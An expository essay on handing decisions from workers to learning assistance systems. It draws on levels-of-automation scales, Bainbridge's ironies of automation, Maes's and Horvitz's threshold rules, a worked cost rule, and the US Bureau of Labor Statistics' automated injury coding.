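# When assistance systems should stop asking workers and start acting on what they have learned

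## What is handed over from worker to system, and in what stages

An assistance system is software that helps a worker with a recurring decision and learns to make that decision from examples, many of them the worker's own answers. Offices use such systems to sort documents, factories to guide assembly, and hospitals to mark suspicious tissue on a screen. When the system has few examples, it has to ask the worker. As examples accumulate, it gets more answers right, and whoever runs it has to decide which decisions to leave with the worker. In a handover, a decision moves from the worker to the system as evidence about the system's competence builds up. A hand-back returns some or all of those decisions to the worker after conditions change or the system fails. Much of this vocabulary comes from control rooms and cockpits, where engineers and psychologists faced the problem decades before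 offices did.

Suppose a clerk in a city works department reads about a thousand reports a week from residents about things that are broken. She gives each one a category (pothole, street light, blocked drain, water main), which determines the crew that gets the job. When the department installs a classifier, she still types every category at first, and the software stores each report with her answer. By spring the software fills in the category before she opens a report, and she presses Enter to accept it or types over it. By the following winter the software files most reports and sends the crews without her, and she sees only the exceptions, such as a photograph with no text or a smell that might be gas.

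The clerk has worked with the system in three modes. In ask mode the system requests her answer, in suggest mode it proposes one for her to confirm, and in act mode it carries out its own. One system can use different modes for different reports on the same morning. That winter, the classifier acts on potholes but still asks about the gas smell. The mode usually depends on the system's confidence, its own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The department sets a threshold, the level of confidence above which the system moves from asking to suggesting, or from suggesting to acting.

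A threshold is only as reliable as the classifier's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Of the reports it classifies with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be right. If only seven in ten are, the classifier is overconfident and the threshold lets through more errors than the department meant to accept. If 700 of the week's 1,000 reports pass a threshold of 0.95 and calibration is good, the department should expect at most 35 wrong categories among them, and nobody will check those 35 before a crew drives out. Calibration is an average over a group of cases, so a classifier can be well calibrated over the whole week but badly overconfident on the twenty reports about water mains.

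### Levels of automation

The best-known way of grading such arrangements is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens returned to it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed a version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard. The table loosely follows the FAA's wording and adds the works department and the three modes.

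| Level | What the system does | In the works department | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Empty field | Ask |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | Menu of all categories | Ask |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Menu of the three likeliest | Ask |
| 4 | Suggests one | Likeliest category beside an empty field | Suggest |
| 5 | Executes if the person approves | Prefilled field, Enter sends the crew | Suggest |
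| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto | Crew goes in an hour unless the clerk objects | Act |
| 7 | Executes, then informs | Crew goes, clerk gets a notice | Act |
| 8 | Informs only on request | Crew goes, clerk can open a log | Act |
| 9 | Informs only if the system finds it necessary | Clerk hears of cases the software selects | Act |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Clerk hears nothing | Act |

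The scale fits less well at its lower levels. It grades how much authority the machine has, which at level 1 is none, but a system in ask mode is already collecting the answers it will later rely on. Level 3 is also a borderline case, because a menu of three categories already steers the clerk, even though she still chooses the answer.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second idea that matters at least as much for a handover. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision), each of which can have its own level of automation. The works department could let software extract the address from every report and compute the most likely category, but keep deciding at level 4. Or it could automate only the dispatch and leave every decision to the clerk. A job therefore rarely has a single level of automation, and the worker may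 hand over only one of the four functions to the system.

Where uncertainty and risk are greater, the FAA advises that automation go no higher than level 4, suggesting a preferred alternative. On a strict reading, this rules out even the prefilled field for gas leaks. The advice depends on the stakes as well as on how well the system performs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay about software that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, presents a newer scheme that grades agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It goes further than the FAA, and its central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability. A designer can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow task. If that is right, and it seems hard to dispute, a good track record never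 brings about a handover by itself. Somebody has to choose the handover, and could choose instead to leave a highly accurate system in suggest mode.

The levels are better for naming an arrangement than for predicting what people will do in it. In a reply to Kaber, another human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating.

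### Necessary and corrective roles

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, a break that the scale's even numbering hides. At level 5 the process cannot produce an output without her, and the paper compares her to a gate. At level 6 the output comes by default and she can only prevent or change it, so the paper compares her to a switch. If the clerk is off sick, the reports pile up at level 5, while at level 6 the crews drive out as usual. The screen may look nearly identical at both levels, and a designer can move a system from level 5 to level 6 with one setting that counts an unanswered suggestion as accepted after an hour.

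People use the phrase "human in the loop" both when a system needs a person's input and when a person can only override its decision. Clearing up this ambiguity is part of Baum and Laux's aim. Their first example is an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries about the cases it is least certain of (active learning), and without whom it gets no label. Their second is a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, which otherwise goes through.

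How much a worker in the corrective role can correct depends on timing. If the department holds the day's categories until five o'clock and the clerk looks through them at four, she can still stop a wrong dispatch. If she reads last week's log on Monday, the crews have already gone out, and she can only change what the classifier does next. A supervisor can also act in advance, for instance by ruling that the software may never file a report that mentions gas. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory control. Control is synchronous if the correction can arrive before the decision takes effect, however much time has passed. An override is a worker's decision to reject, change or reverse what the system proposed or did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining or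 redesigning the system as interventions.

Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where the system needs a person's approval to act, is not always safer than a switch, where a person can step in to stop it. A clerk who presses Enter a thousand times a week without reading is required for every decision but oversees none of them, while someone outside the process with the preparation, information and authority to step in may protect residents better. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which Baum co-wrote, takes the same view of routine approval. That view is surely right. The larger claim about switches depends partly on Baum and Laux's definition of oversight as a corrective role, and only evidence could settle how often a real switch works better than a gate with a bored approver.

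One person tends to hold both roles. The clerk in her winter routine is a gate for the gas smell and, if she can open the log, a switch for the potholes. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict because a person who helps run a process has less distance from it. When no second person is available on the spot, they propose that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software show the worker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

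### Two kinds of experience

After a year of use, the system has data about the task, some fifty thousand reports with categories attached, and the clerk has familiarity with the system. She has noticed that it classifies any puddle as a blocked drain, and she has also got used to pressing Enter. The department might call both of these a year's experience with the classifier. People confuse the two because they grow over the same period, but one can exist without the other. A clerk who starts on Monday works with a well-trained classifier that she does not know at all. If the supplier replaces the model over a weekend, the existing clerk is still familiar only with the old one.

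*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction about who has to learn. When the user and agent collaborate as equals, the user has to learn which tasks are worth delegating. When the agent leads and only consults the user, more of the learning falls to the agent, which needs to know something about what the user can usefully contribute and when to ask for it.

The quality of the data also changes as the handover proceeds. In ask mode, every stored category is the clerk's own judgement. In suggest mode, the clerk may press Enter out of agreement or haste, and the stored pair looks the same either way. In act mode, the clerk supplies no new answers for the cases the system files, unless the department draws an audit sample, in which a person decides randomly picked cases without seeing the system's answer. Fifty thousand confirmed suggestions are therefore weaker evidence of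 competence than fifty thousand independent answers, though a report to management could easily combine the two into one figure.

Useful supervision needs a view that is at least partly independent of the system, and familiarity can reduce that independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. Over time, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, so even a decision to override an alert comes partly from the system.

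Three further terms describe what can go wrong on the worker's side. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. In April the clerk reads each report to the end, but by July only its first line. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention, so a clerk who also answers the telephone is more prone to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice over other evidence that contradicts it. A resident writes that water is coming up through the road after three dry weeks, the system suggests "blocked drain", and the clerk reads both and accepts the suggestion. Deskilling is the loss of a worker's ability to do the task unaided, or the failure to acquire it. After two years the clerk is unsure which drains belong to the city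 and which to the water company, and the colleague who joined last winter never learned the difference.

Complacency and bias overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. The FAA standard counts two errors as automation bias: failing to notice a problem when the automation fails, and accepting its decision without cross-checking or despite contrary information. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, connects wrong advice with bias and missing advice with complacency. It helps a department choosing a remedy to know whether the clerk failed to check or checked and accepted the system's answer anyway. According to the FAA standard, early training may reduce how often people new to automation accept wrong advice, but it is less likely to help with unnoticed failures or with the errors of expert users.

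### Bainbridge's argument about practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about deskilling, which predates all of these classifiers. The paper is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. In its account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

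Workers need skill to take over from a system, and they lose that skill without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people readily recall what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Because operators are summoned when something is wrong and unusual action is needed, they ought to be more skilled than average, but automation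 has removed their chance to practice.

Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where little happens. Monitoring experiments have since examined this weakness in detail. Bainbridge mentions the old remedy of making operators keep a log, but observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also unclear on what basis operators should judge the computer's decisions if the company installed it because it decides better than they do.

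All of this may not show in the first years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

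Only part of this applies to the clerk. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that cites little data on how fast skills fade, and studies of medical specialists have only begun to fill that gap. Her point about manual timing has no counterpart in sorting reports, and a doubtful report, unlike a pressurised reactor, can usually wait while the clerk looks something up. Her point about knowledge applies better, as does her qualification that operators get plenty of practice in normal work where alarms are frequent. A clerk who handles three hundred exceptions a week is still practising, although mostly on hard cases with few ordinary ones for comparison, while a clerk who handles only three is in the position Bainbridge described.

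She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that seemed laughable. For the works department, this would mean an hour of ordinary reports with the category field left empty. If the department drew those reports at random, they would also serve as its audit sample.

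## Calendar and email assistants: a rule for asking, suggesting or acting

Research on office assistants in the 1990s produced two ways to choose the thresholds the works department needs. Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Laboratory, let users set thresholds by hand after they had seen how often the software was right. Eric Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, calculated them from the benefit of helping and the harm of interfering. Both researchers worked on meetings and email, where mistakes usually do little harm.

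### Maes's two thresholds

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes, a "mail clerk" that files messages and a "calendar manager" that answers meeting invitations. Maes and Kozierok expected such agents to work only where a user's behaviour is repetitive and differs from other people's. Without repetition the agent has nothing to learn, and if everyone behaved alike, an engineer might do better to write the rules once. Maes's 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, sets out the wider programme. According to *Agents*, Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, it poses a problem of competence (how the agent learns when and how to help) and one of trust (how the user comes to feel comfortable delegating).

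The calendar agent starts by storing each action the user takes to accept, decline or move a meeting, along with a description of the situation. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) present a version of the agent that uses 32 details to describe the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week.

When a new invitation arrives, the agent measures its distance from each stored situation by adding up the differences between their details. Details that have correlated with particular actions in the past get more weight. For example, if the user nearly always accepts meetings called by the director, the sender counts heavily in an invitation from the director. Two values of a detail are close if the user has tended to respond to them in the same way, so Tuesday may be close to Wednesday and far from Friday.

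The agent then looks at the five closest cases. Each action among them gets a score, to which nearer cases contribute more, and the agent predicts the action with the highest score. It also computes a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is how many of the five cases show that action and lie within a fixed maximum distance. The values d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases in which she did something else, and n is n₁ + n₂. If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero.

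Suppose all five cases are within range. The user accepted four of the meetings, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined one at a distance of 6. The agent predicts that she will accept, with a confidence of 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or about 0.92. If only three cases are within range, two accepted and one declined at the same distances, the confidence drops to 0.5. The formula therefore gives a lower confidence when few past cases resemble the new invitation.

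The user sets two thresholds on this confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggests an action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking. Below both, it leaves the invitation to the user and watches what she does, which is a way of asking without posing a question. She can set different thresholds for different actions, such as a higher do-it threshold for those that are hard to reverse. Kozierok and Maes also describe a partial handover, in which the agent acts alone only if the meeting is at least a certain time away, which would leave her time to notice a mistake. The agent keeps a list of everything it has done on its own, which she can open at any time.

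The formula does not ensure that this confidence is calibrated, so a user who read a do-it threshold of 0.9 as a probability could be badly misled. To address this, Maes and Kozierok propose showing the user a graph of the agent's past predictions, with the right and wrong ones marked at their level of confidence, so that she can set her thresholds where wrong predictions become rare. This lets her check calibration by eye, which works as long as future invitations resemble past ones.

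After each decision, the agent adds the situation and the action to its memory. When it was wrong, it also asks whether it misjudged the importance of a person or topic, and adjusts its rating. The user can teach it directly with an invented example, such as by dragging a blank message from a particular sender into a folder. Once the memory is full, the agent deletes its oldest cases, which helps it follow the user's changing habits.

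Kozierok and Maes treat an accepted suggestion the same as a decision the user made independently. This matters for a handover because a bad suggestion accepted in haste will be among the closest cases for the next similar invitation, and the agent will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

The published tests used simulated users. Kozierok and Maes invented a research group made up of a professor, her director and six students, gave each person a timetable and preferences, and worked out how each would answer several months of invitations. Seven agents then predicted the answers. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer, confidence in right predictions tended to rise, and confidence in wrong ones stayed low. A rule with two thresholds depends on this pattern, but the simulated people followed preferences the experimenters had written.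 Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real users to slow the agents' learning, and had only begun testing the calendar agent on colleagues.

Later accounts identify more weaknesses. The University of Calgary's *Criteria for Building Interface Agents*, a course summary, lists a slow start and trouble with completely new situations, and says that a new agent can ask more experienced agents for advice. Fleming and Cohen examined the two-threshold design in 1999. According to Dalhousie University notes on their work, they found that it is sometimes unclear which action the agent should select, and that users may come to mistrust an agent that tells them too little about what it automates. Their revised design asks the user for clarification in ambiguous cases and lets her set how much asking she will tolerate.

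### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook, to show how software could derive its thresholds for asking and acting. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If LookOut acted, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. If it couldn't find an exact time, it showed her the most likely day, week or month instead. A wrong guess therefore mostly just opened a window she didn't want.

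LookOut could do nothing, ask the user whether she wanted help, or act without asking. Each choice has one value if she wants to schedule something and another if she doesn't. Horvitz calls these values utilities and puts them on a scale from zero to one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| LookOut's choice | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
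| Go ahead | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two values, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that she wants to schedule, the expected utility is 1 − 0.4p for doing nothing, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking and 0.2 + 0.8p for going ahead. LookOut picks the choice with the highest expected utility. With these numbers, it does nothing when p is below 0.4, asks when p is between 0.4 and about 0.86, and goes ahead when p is higher.

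If the assistant can't ask, acting has the higher expected utility when the probability p that the worker wants the action exceeds h/(h + g), where h is the loss from an unwanted action and g is the gain from a wanted one. Here h is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and g is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the threshold is about 0.67.

The threshold changes with the situation. If the user is deep in other work, a window that pops up for no reason does more harm. Lowering its utility from 0.2 to zero raises the threshold to about 0.71. If she is in a hurry, having to open the calendar herself is a greater burden, and lowering that utility from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the threshold to 0.5. Maes's thresholds, by contrast, change only when the user changes them.

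LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a view about utilities. Somebody who lets software act only at a probability of 0.99 or higher is treating its mistakes as serious, even if she never worked out how serious. Lumière, the earlier research project from which Microsoft derived its Office Assistant, also had a "volume control" for the probability at which help appeared. *Making Agents Less Annoying* recalls this with some irony, given the Office Assistant's reputation.

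Two smaller features of LookOut would be useful in a works department. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would have acted, and users could hover over the icon to read what it would have done. They could then compare its decisions with their own before handing anything over. LookOut also treated silence as a refusal, so if a user did not answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A system that counts an unanswered suggestion as accepted would go ahead and act.

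Horvitz's paper explains the rule but doesn't test whether people were better off with it. Its user data cover only how long several people read a message before opening the calendar, a time that grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. The reasoning has lasted better than the product, and Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents it to students as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

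### A cost rule for the three modes

LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted help at all. The works department knows that every report needs a category and is unsure only whether the system has the right one. It can therefore use a simpler rule, in which each mode (asking, suggesting or acting) has an expected loss per case.

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right. Let L be the loss from an uncaught error, a the loss from asking the worker, and r the loss from having her review a suggestion. The catch rate c is the share of the system's wrong suggestions that she stops.

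- Asking costs a.
- Suggesting costs r + (1 − c)(1 − p)L.
- Acting costs (1 − p)L.

The system is wrong with probability 1 − p. In act mode all of its errors get through, and in suggest mode a share 1 − c of them do. The rule assumes that the worker's own answer is always right, so asking carries no risk of error. It also assumes that the system is well calibrated.

Comparing the costs in pairs gives three thresholds:

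- Suggesting is cheaper than asking when p is above 1 − (a − r)/((1 − c)L).
- Acting is cheaper than suggesting when p is above 1 − r/(cL).
- Acting is cheaper than asking when p is above 1 − a/L.

In an invented example, a wrong category wastes 20 minutes of other people's time (L = 20). The clerk needs 1 minute to classify a report herself (a = 1) and 0.3 minutes to review a prefilled category (r = 0.3). If she catches 80 per cent of wrong suggestions (c = 0.8), suggesting takes the least time on average for p between 0.825 and about 0.981. The system should ask below that range and act above it.

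If she catches only 14 per cent (c = 0.14), suggesting never takes the least time, so the system should ask below p = 0.95 and act above it. The table gives the time for each option in minutes per report.

| p | Ask | Suggest, c = 0.8 | Suggest, c = 0.14 | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.46 | 6.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

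At p = 0.90 and with the low catch rate, making a suggestion leads to a slightly higher expected loss than letting the system act alone, because the clerk stops too few errors to make up for the 18 seconds she spends on each report. Asking her outright would halve the loss.

Suggesting is the lowest-cost option for some range of p only if c is greater than r/a, the cost of reviewing divided by the cost of asking. Here the clerk has to catch more than 30 per cent of the errors. The condition does not depend on the cost of an error, so the stakes alone cannot justify a review step. I think this is the most useful result of the rule, because a prefilled field looks like a cautious step between asking and acting, and managers may adopt it without measuring c. Researchers have measured c for people who supervise coding agents.

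The rule leaves out the time the clerk needs to enter the right category after she catches a wrong suggestion. If that takes her the usual minute, the threshold for suggesting rises from 0.825 to about 0.854, and the threshold for acting hardly moves. The rule also assumes that she makes no mistakes herself, which matters more. If she is wrong in 5 per cent of the reports she classifies, asking takes 2 minutes on average instead of 1, and the point at which acting takes less time than asking falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A department that assumes perfect clerks will therefore keep asking them for too long, at least on this count.

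The catch rate may also fall as p rises, because workers become complacent. The value of p must come from a more reliable source than the software's own estimate, which is why the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used audited data to set its thresholds for coding injury reports.

The rule also adds up minutes that different people lose. In Maes's and Horvitz's designs, the user who sets the threshold is largely the one who puts up with the mistakes. In the works department, a manager sets it, the clerk spends the minute, and a resident waits beside a flooded road while the wrong crew turns round. If L counts only the department's own losses, the system will start acting too early from the resident's point of view.

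### What a worker's answer is worth besides the answer

The rule counts a question to the clerk only as a loss, but her answer also gives the system a new example, and answering keeps her in practice. Let v be the combined value of these two benefits, also measured in minutes. The net loss from asking is then a − v, and acting has a lower expected loss than asking only when p is above 1 − (a − v)/L.

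With the low catch rate and v = 0.5, the threshold for acting rises from 0.95 to 0.975. If v reaches 1, the benefit of asking fully offsets the burden of the question, so the system should never act alone, however confident it is.

With the high catch rate, v = 0.5 raises the threshold for suggesting from 0.825 to 0.95 but leaves the threshold for acting at about 0.981. Once v passes 0.625, suggesting is no longer the best mode for any p, so the system should go straight from asking to acting. At v = 0.8, it should act only when p is above 0.99. All of this assumes that the system and the clerk learn nothing when the clerk reviews a suggestion. That slightly understates what they learn, though neither learns much from a hasty confirmation.

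The two parts of v change differently over time. A new example is worth a lot in the first month and very little after fifty thousand reports, unless the city adds a category or residents start describing things differently. Practice does not lose value in this way, and probably becomes more valuable as the clerk answers fewer reports, since each one is a larger part of the practice she has left. A department that considers only training data will let v fall towards zero and conclude that it can stop asking her.

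Horvitz lists continued learning among his twelve principles, and LookOut kept storing messages as new examples. But the utilities it used to decide whether to ask about a message did not include the value of what it would learn from the answer. Including the value of practice for the user would have been odd in a calendar program, because people don't need to practice opening a calendar.

Nobody knows v precisely, and raising the threshold is a clumsy way to account for it. The extra questions would all come from reports just below the new threshold, so the clerk would still see none of the easy ones. An audit sample, like the clerk's hour of ordinary reports with an empty field, covers the whole range.

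### Shneiderman's objection and Maes's reply

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought the approach took too much control away from users. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of every action at once and can reverse it. Maes and Kozierok had addressed an earlier form of his objection in 1993. They accepted that an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start would leave users feeling that they had lost control, but argued that an agent that develops slowly gives the user time to learn how it decides. It can also explain each suggestion by showing her similar past cases.

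Shneiderman and Maes debated the matter in public twice in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman argued that people who can predict what software will do feel in control of it, and that people who feel in control are willing to take responsibility for the result. In his view, an agent that acts on its guess about what they want weakens both their sense of control and their willingness to take responsibility. In a position statement for the second debate, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he doubted that software could easily determine people's intentions and warned that users might feel anxious and unable to control it.

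When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped them. He also gave an example of what people can notice when they look at the data themselves. His group had plotted about 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department to see how long decisions took. Unexpected lines in the plot looked like a bug until the researchers clicked on them and found young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. A clerk who no longer sees the pothole reports could miss a similar pattern, such as twenty reports from one street in a week.

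He did accept adaptive methods that work out of sight, as when a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do.

Maes replied that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users still need a good interface and must be able to bypass the agent. This was milder than her position statement, which had said that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". She granted that people who delegate give up some control, but not all of it. She compared the agent to a car mechanic. She tells him what to fix, does not mind how he does it, and would not want to do it herself even if the engine had a perfect interface. She thought computer users had too much to keep track of, and many had little training, so they would have to delegate some of it. She worked on problems where an error, such as a web page that turns out to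 be uninteresting, does little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right.

I think Shneiderman has the stronger argument on predictability, because of how the thresholds work. As a learning agent gains confidence, it may suggest an answer to one kind of invitation on Monday and send the answer itself on Friday. Horvitz's rule makes the assistant still harder to predict, because it can treat the same message differently when the user is busy. Both designs partly address the problem. Maes's list of automated actions lets the user see afterwards what changed, and LookOut let the user set when it retrained, so a department could at least announce when the thresholds are about to change.

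Maes was right that people will delegate tedious work, and her condition that errors have only minor consequences is the one the cost rule expresses through L. Her comparison with a car mechanic fits a workplace less well. She used it to answer another criticism, that agents make their users dumb. She conceded that to some extent they do, since someone who never repairs a car never learns how, but said this was no problem as long as an agent is always available. The clerk, however, is supposed to check the agent's work, and she has to do the work herself when the agent hands it back.

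## Injury coding at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2014 to 2023

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics handed injury coding over from people to software, then twice handed part of it back, and has published figures for every year. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects between 200,000 and 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year. Employers briefly describe the worker's job, what the worker was doing, what happened and what caused the harm, and the Bureau assigns each description six codes. If a nurse strains her lower back while catching a patient who slips, five of the codes stand for registered nurse, strain, lower back, overexertion in catching, and patient. The sixth code is for a secondary source of the injury, which this case doesn't have.

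Before the 2014 survey, staff in state and regional offices assigned every code by hand. Alexander Measure, a Bureau economist who worked on automating the coding, estimated in *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (2013) that it took about five minutes a case and more than 20,000 hours a year, equivalent to ten full-time jobs. Coders chose from about 840 occupation codes, 440 event codes and 1,400 source codes. Software using hand-written rules would have handled the variety of answers poorly. In *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (2014), Measure counted more than 2,000 different job titles among the 10,325 janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey, and in over 80 per cent of these cases the title contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

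### How the software took over the codes

The Bureau already had years of its coders' answers on file, so its software did not have to start by asking, as the works department's classifier did. For his 2014 paper, Measure trained models on about 260,000 cases from the 2011 survey. The Bureau chose logistic regression, which learns how strongly each word counts towards each code. For example, "nurse" counts heavily towards registered nurse and hardly at all towards roofer. To code a new case, the software adds up these weights and converts the totals into probabilities. It selects the most probable code and uses that probability as its confidence. In Measure's simplified example with three codes, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The software would assign the third code itself if the confidence threshold were 0.6, but would leave the case to a person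 if it were 0.8.

In 2013, Measure was investigating three uses for such a model: pointing reviewers to codes that looked unlikely, offering coders the likeliest codes to choose from, and assigning codes itself when its confidence was high enough. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, the Bureau at first used the model only to check codes that people had assigned. From the 2014 survey on, the software assigned the codes that passed the confidence threshold and people assigned the rest. The software computes a confidence for each code separately, so it may assign the code for the nurse's occupation and leave the event to a coder.

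The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the percentage of each type of code that was assigned automatically. The last column here is the unweighted average of the other six.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
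| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 51 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 | 85 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

The averages agree with the Bureau's totals of about 85 per cent for 2019 and 92 per cent for 2021–22. A Labor Department official quoted by Federal News Network gave a figure of 97 per cent, which is higher than the table shows for any code in any year.

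More coded cases explain only part of the rise. The shares for nature and part of body did not move between 2016 and 2017, although the Bureau had another year of coded cases. They rose by about 25 percentage points in 2018, when the Bureau replaced logistic regression with a neural network. The new model took more account of word order, so it could distinguish a man falling on a car from a car falling on a man. It also read words letter by letter, which helped with misspellings such as "lansaper" for landscaper. The shares for source and event rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2021, when the Bureau switched to a transformer pretrained on a large body of general text. People also had to decide each year which codes the software would assign. It assigned no secondary sources until 2019 and then assigned 91 per cent of them.

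### Setting thresholds against a gold standard

To find out whether the software was good enough, the Bureau needed codes more reliable than those on file. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how it got them. The Bureau drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey, hid their codes and had three experts in different regions code each case independently. Specialists in the national office settled disagreements. The resulting codes, which the Bureau treats as true, are the gold standard.

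On average, two experts agreed on only 70.4 per cent of the codes. Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, still cite agreement of about 70 per cent as a reason to use computers. Two coders who were each right 84 per cent of the time and never made the same mistake would agree about that often. But some of the disagreement comes from cases with no obvious answer. An employer may give the job title as "firefighter/paramedic", which the classification splits into two codes. Training data can't remove that ambiguity, and the national office's ruling is partly a convention.

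Measure compared three sets of codes with the gold standard. The manual codes were the ones the Bureau originally assigned in 2011, after automatic consistency checks and state and national reviews. The table gives the percentage of each set that was right.

| Code | Manual process, 2011 | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
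| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | no model | 85.0 |

A model trained on the coders' answers can be right more often than the coders when their mistakes are scattered. If most coders give a certain kind of case the right code and the rest choose various wrong ones, a model trained on thousands of such cases learns the majority's answer. But if most of them misread a rule in the same way, the model learns that mistake.

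The software's advantage was smaller where users of the statistics need less detail. When Measure compared only the first two digits of each code, a common level for published tables, logistic regression did slightly worse than the manual process on events (81.4 per cent against 82.1) and sources (77.1 against 78.7). The Bureau initially had models for five codes, and it began automating these two last. That order is consistent with starting where the software had the clearest lead, though the Bureau has not given that as its reason. Both people and models also did poorly on rare codes. On a score that weights every occupation equally, however rare, the neural network reached 56 out of 100 and the manual process 46.

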